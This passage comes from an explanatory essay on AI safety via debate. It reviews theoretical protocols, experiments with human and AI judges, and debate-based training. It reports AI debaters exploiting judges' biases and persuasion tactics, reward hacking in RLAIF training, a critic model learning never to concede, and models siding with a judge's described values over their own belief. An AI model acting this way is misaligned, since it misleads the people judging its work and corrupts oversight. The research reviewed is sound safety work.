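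A true answer can therefore lose if every argument the prover could make for it is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments are unstable. So a win is much stronger evidence that an answer is true than a loss is that it is false. The protocol is better suited to questions that depend on many pieces of evidence than to proofs in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because they had originally defined stability incorrectly. The definition above comes from the July 2026 version.

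### How many checks a debate needs

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a model claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field are correct and support its conclusion, when in fact fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it listed must then be wrong or fail to support the conclusion, so a critic who checks one listed paper at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the model. If the model claims only 50 papers out of 99, the critic might have to check all 50 to find an error, so the rules let the critic win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

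In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, and their estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does.

The critic's chance of success shrinks quickly as an argument gains levels. If it is 25% at each of five levels, the critic reaches a false claim at the bottom in one debate out of 1,024. A person would have to judge about 3,000 such debates to have a 95% chance of seeing the critic succeed at least once. That is still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of an argument in which each claim splits into 99 others at each of the five levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if people's verdicts are its only source of information about human judgment.

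In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reach a much smaller number by assuming all-powerful debaters. Red writes out a whole calculation, and Blue points to one wrong step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits (yes-or-no pieces of information), 20 to identify the step and three to check it. The two results are compatible because one check is enough if Blue knows where the mistake is, but a critic that doesn't know has to search for it.

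### What the method needs from its judges

Li and colleagues treat the verdict on the last claim as correct. A real judge can get it wrong, so Irving and Askell argue that whether debate works depends on facts about people, which social scientists are better placed to study than computer scientists. Models trained only to win will learn to do whatever persuades the judge. A debater can win by pointing out the judge's bias if she is willing to correct it, or by confirming the bias if that is what she likes to hear.

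Irving and Askell think debate might amplify a judge's existing ability, so that judges above some threshold would reach better verdicts than they could alone, while those below it would reach worse ones. They call this an intuition and don't know whether most people are above such a threshold. The same person may also be above it for some questions and below it for others. Irving and colleagues had already raised a specific worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports some evidence that debaters can exploit biases, though such results depend on the task.

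In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who chose the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised this and so didn't correct the mistake. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the debate.

They also suggest looking for "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates, by analogy with the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's research who forecast world events better than many professionals. Researchers would have to find out whether someone who is good at judging debates about physics is also good at judging debates about law.

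Developers could instead take a majority vote among judges. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%. A vote also helps much less when the judges share a bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that more diverse juries might reduce this risk.

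Occasional wrong verdicts could also do lasting damage during training. Most of the theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have to learn this from her verdicts and never see the correct answers. Such models may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best possible learner makes only a fixed number of mistakes if every verdict is right. If some verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes is at least proportional to that fixed number multiplied by the number of wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning, where the model is shown the answers, mistakes grow roughly in step with the number of those answers that are wrong. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much harm a few wrong verdicts would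 do in practice.

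## Experiments with judges of AI debates

Researchers can measure how often judges of AI debates reach the wrong verdict by using questions to which the researchers already know the answers. Typically, they tell one AI debater to argue for the correct answer and another to argue for an incorrect one. A judge who doesn't know which answer is correct reads the debate and picks one. The debaters are often copies of the same model, so neither is a better expert for the judge to identify.

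The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The debaters need some advantage over the judge, who would otherwise have nothing to learn from them. In some experiments, the debaters can quote from a story that the judge can't see. In others, the judge sees everything the debaters see but knows less about the subject or is worse at mathematics or programming.

A judge's score after a debate is little evidence that the debate helped her, because she might have known the answer already. Some researchers therefore ask for her answer before the debate too, or have other judges answer alone. Many also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. That answer is usually wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this can make consultancy artificially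 weak, since the adviser must sometimes defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. Outside experiments, a single adviser such as a patient's only doctor may be wrong, but his recommendation isn't assigned at random.

### Results before 2025

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts that in the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text but used AI debaters, and their judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This suggests that persuasive skill helped the true side more than the false one.

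Hidden texts make the judge's task unusual, however, because a debater who quotes a decisive sentence gives her direct evidence, and she doesn't need to infer anything from how well the debater argues. The advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic without hidden texts and found smaller gains over consultancy. Judges who saw debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

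### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 who accepted mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

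Each participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, talked for three rounds with either one copy of GPT-4o or two opposing copies, and then answered again. Participants could ask questions during the rounds, and the models had sources they could cite.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
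| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a statistically significant difference. The gap was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, also significant, and 4.7 points for sceptics, which may be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the gap was wider for the mainstream group mainly because consultancy had misled them. The 896 conversations came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than conversations with 896 separate judges.

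The effect of consultancy depended heavily on which answer the adviser had to defend. Accuracy, calculated from Rahman and colleagues' figures, rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. When nobody challenged the adviser, these judges could not reliably tell a good case from a bad one.

Debate also made judges' confidence somewhat more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

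### Unfamiliar science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people on subjects most of them knew little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, one statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it had funded research into them and decided they weren't viable. Roughly half the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

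Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, debated each pair. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Among 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

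The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. The difference of nearly 19 points between the groups' improvements is therefore not a reliable measure of debate's advantage. After the experiment, 53 of the 92 people in the debate group were right, compared with 39 of the 80 in the consultancy group. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.24, so chance could easily explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that debate beats consultancy.

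The evidence that reading the debates helped is stronger. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither change was significant by itself. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure of 16 points, but chance would very rarely produce a gain this large (p < 0.001 in a simple test).

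Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their original question. The researchers think the benefit of debate may carry over to related questions, but the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so these people may have been guessing.

Consultancy increased people's confidence without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for the 92 people who read a debate. After a debate, confidence was a somewhat useful guide to accuracy. Debate readers who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all debate readers, but only 28% of the judgments were that confident.

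### Keeping right answers

Both experiments suggest that debate mainly protects people from being talked out of right answers. The table shows the share of initially wrong answers that people corrected and the share of initially right answers that they gave up, calculated from the published results. The figures for debates about science combine the three groups.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
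|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancy in either experiment, but people who started with the right answer were much more likely to keep it in a debate. This makes sense, because somebody in a debate always defends the truth, while in consultancy an adviser with a false answer meets no opposition. A novice may therefore benefit from hearing a second expert even if she can't tell which of them argues better, since the second may give her a reason to keep a correct view.

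This benefit depends on one debater having the right answer. If two real experts are both wrong, their exchange might persuade a novice to give up a true belief.

### Votes and discussions

To test whether several judges do better than one, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement from before to after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028).

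These were the highest scores people achieved in the study, but the votes reuse the answers of people in the groups already described, so they are not separate evidence that debate works. Voting improved on individual judgment about as much as one would expect. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72, so it may have made no real difference.

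Talking to one another didn't make the judges more accurate. In the group whose accuracy had risen to 63.0% after the debate, accuracy was 62.2% after a discussion of three to ten minutes, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Deliberation did help the mock jurors in the colon cancer case, perhaps because a lawyer had already pointed out the weaker study's faults.

### AI models as judges

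If AI models could judge debates well, developers could use them to supervise other models at far lower cost than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave eight models the same debates, with these results when the models had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
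| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma became significantly worse. Most of the larger models had little room to improve, because they had probably learned the relevant facts in training, but a person who has never read about mirror-image molecules can learn such facts from a debate.

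The smallest models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The arguments were the same in both cases, so their quality can't explain the difference.

The researchers also tried to make the AI judges more like the human participants by instructing half of them to hold a mistaken general belief. Debate then significantly improved the overall accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not that of the other three large models. This result is hard to interpret because the instructions also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model's final answer may depend on which of the two conflicting instructions influenced it more.

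Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results from AI judges with profiles that imitated the study's human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without profiles.

Larger panels were not reliably more accurate. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three, and when panels of three had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that combined different models and different profiles, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the models and the profiles.

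### Whether being right helps a debater

The case for AI debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. The experiments with people offer some support for this, since the true side gained more judges than it lost. But it won only about 59% of verdicts on science and technology and 70% on COVID-19, and many of the COVID-19 judges had the right answer before the debate began.

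*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether a debater argues better for something it believes. The researchers asked four AI models 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and treated the side each model consistently took as its belief. The models then argued both sides against each other, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

All four models won more often when they argued for the side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which side the debater believed, it usually rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, though they aren't sure the comparison applies to AI models.

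The judge's own opinions might also explain the first result. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' opinions, a model arguing for its own belief was often arguing for what the judge already thought. The experiment would then show that a judge is easier to persuade when it already agrees with the speaker, whether or not the speaker is honest.

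When the models could choose a side and the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's belief, the model often defended the judge's view instead. A novice has a similar reason for caution when an expert who already knew her opinion defends it.

In debates where one model could reply to the other within each round, the second speaker also won significantly more often in almost every pairing. The researchers could largely avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time, but a patient who visits two doctors one after the other can't. Grove's radiation oncologist, for example, spoke last, after the surgeons.

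### Debate as a source of rewards

Developers would use debate mainly to train AI models, so they need to know whether it helps a judge reward the right answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this without training any models. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the strong model defended its solution with no critic.

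The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models they tested and had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges mostly stopped approving wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, they were about equally good, so the critic could add little. This explanation seems sensible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

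A single critique helped the judges almost as much as a whole debate, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect on their scores. These judges could check a criticism directly, for example by working through a case in which a program would fail. Someone who can't do that may need the reply more, as Goldman's novice might, since she relies on seeing which expert can answer the other.

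Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained learns to get good verdicts without giving better answers. The danger is greatest when the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

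The researchers trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems, and a smaller model judged the solutions. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. For example, if six of the judge's eight votes approved the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in either version. For comparison, they trained another model by rewarding correct final answers.

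On problems that the models had not trained on, the highest accuracy was 72.6% in the ordinary version, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points that separate training without a critic from training with perfect information:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues describe this improvement as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but it amounts to only about two more correct answers in every hundred.

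After the peak, the judge in the ordinary version became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy remained near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so they would benefit from a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

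These benefits depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without restrictions, the critic won on almost every problem, even when the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues limited its speeches to 150 words, which also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. They think that without a restriction like this, training with debate would normally teach models to exploit the judge.

With training, the critic went from conceding often to conceding rarely, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Refusing to concede was a reasonable way to earn rewards, since the critic gained nothing by admitting that the solver was right. Listeners who treat concessions as a sign of knowledge should expect them to disappear when speakers are rewarded only for winning.

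In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. The ability to identify correct solutions was not enough to make it persuasive, even in mathematics, where a good argument should be unusually easy to recognise.

### How the judges resemble a novice

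A participant who reads two AI models arguing about mirror-image molecules is in some ways a good stand-in for Goldman's novice. She knows little about the subject, can't look anything up, and has to choose between two speakers who both sound informed. In the experiments, such participants did somewhat better than they would have without the debate, and usually better than chance.

Experiments with judges of AI debates do not show that the judges learned anything from the debaters' performance. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, one debater mentioned that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembered seeing Concorde could reject the opposing view without forming an opinion about who had argued better. To test Goldman's inference from better performance to greater expertise, researchers would have to give one debater more knowledge than the other and ask judges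 which one knew more.

The questions were also easier to settle than many that divide experts. Each had one true and one false answer, whereas a surgeon and a radiation oncologist may disagree about a question whose answer nobody can look up. Debates in the experiment on science and technology were at most 600 words long. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them.

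Perhaps the most important difference is that nobody had trained these debaters to win over people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used existing models that were simply told to argue for one side, and in the second the debaters didn't know what their judge believed. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models were especially persuasive when they adapted their arguments to a person's background. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people, rhetorical presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Reading a debate about science and technology improved accuracy by only slightly more, ten points, so a debater that learned to rely on presentation might cancel much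 of the benefit.
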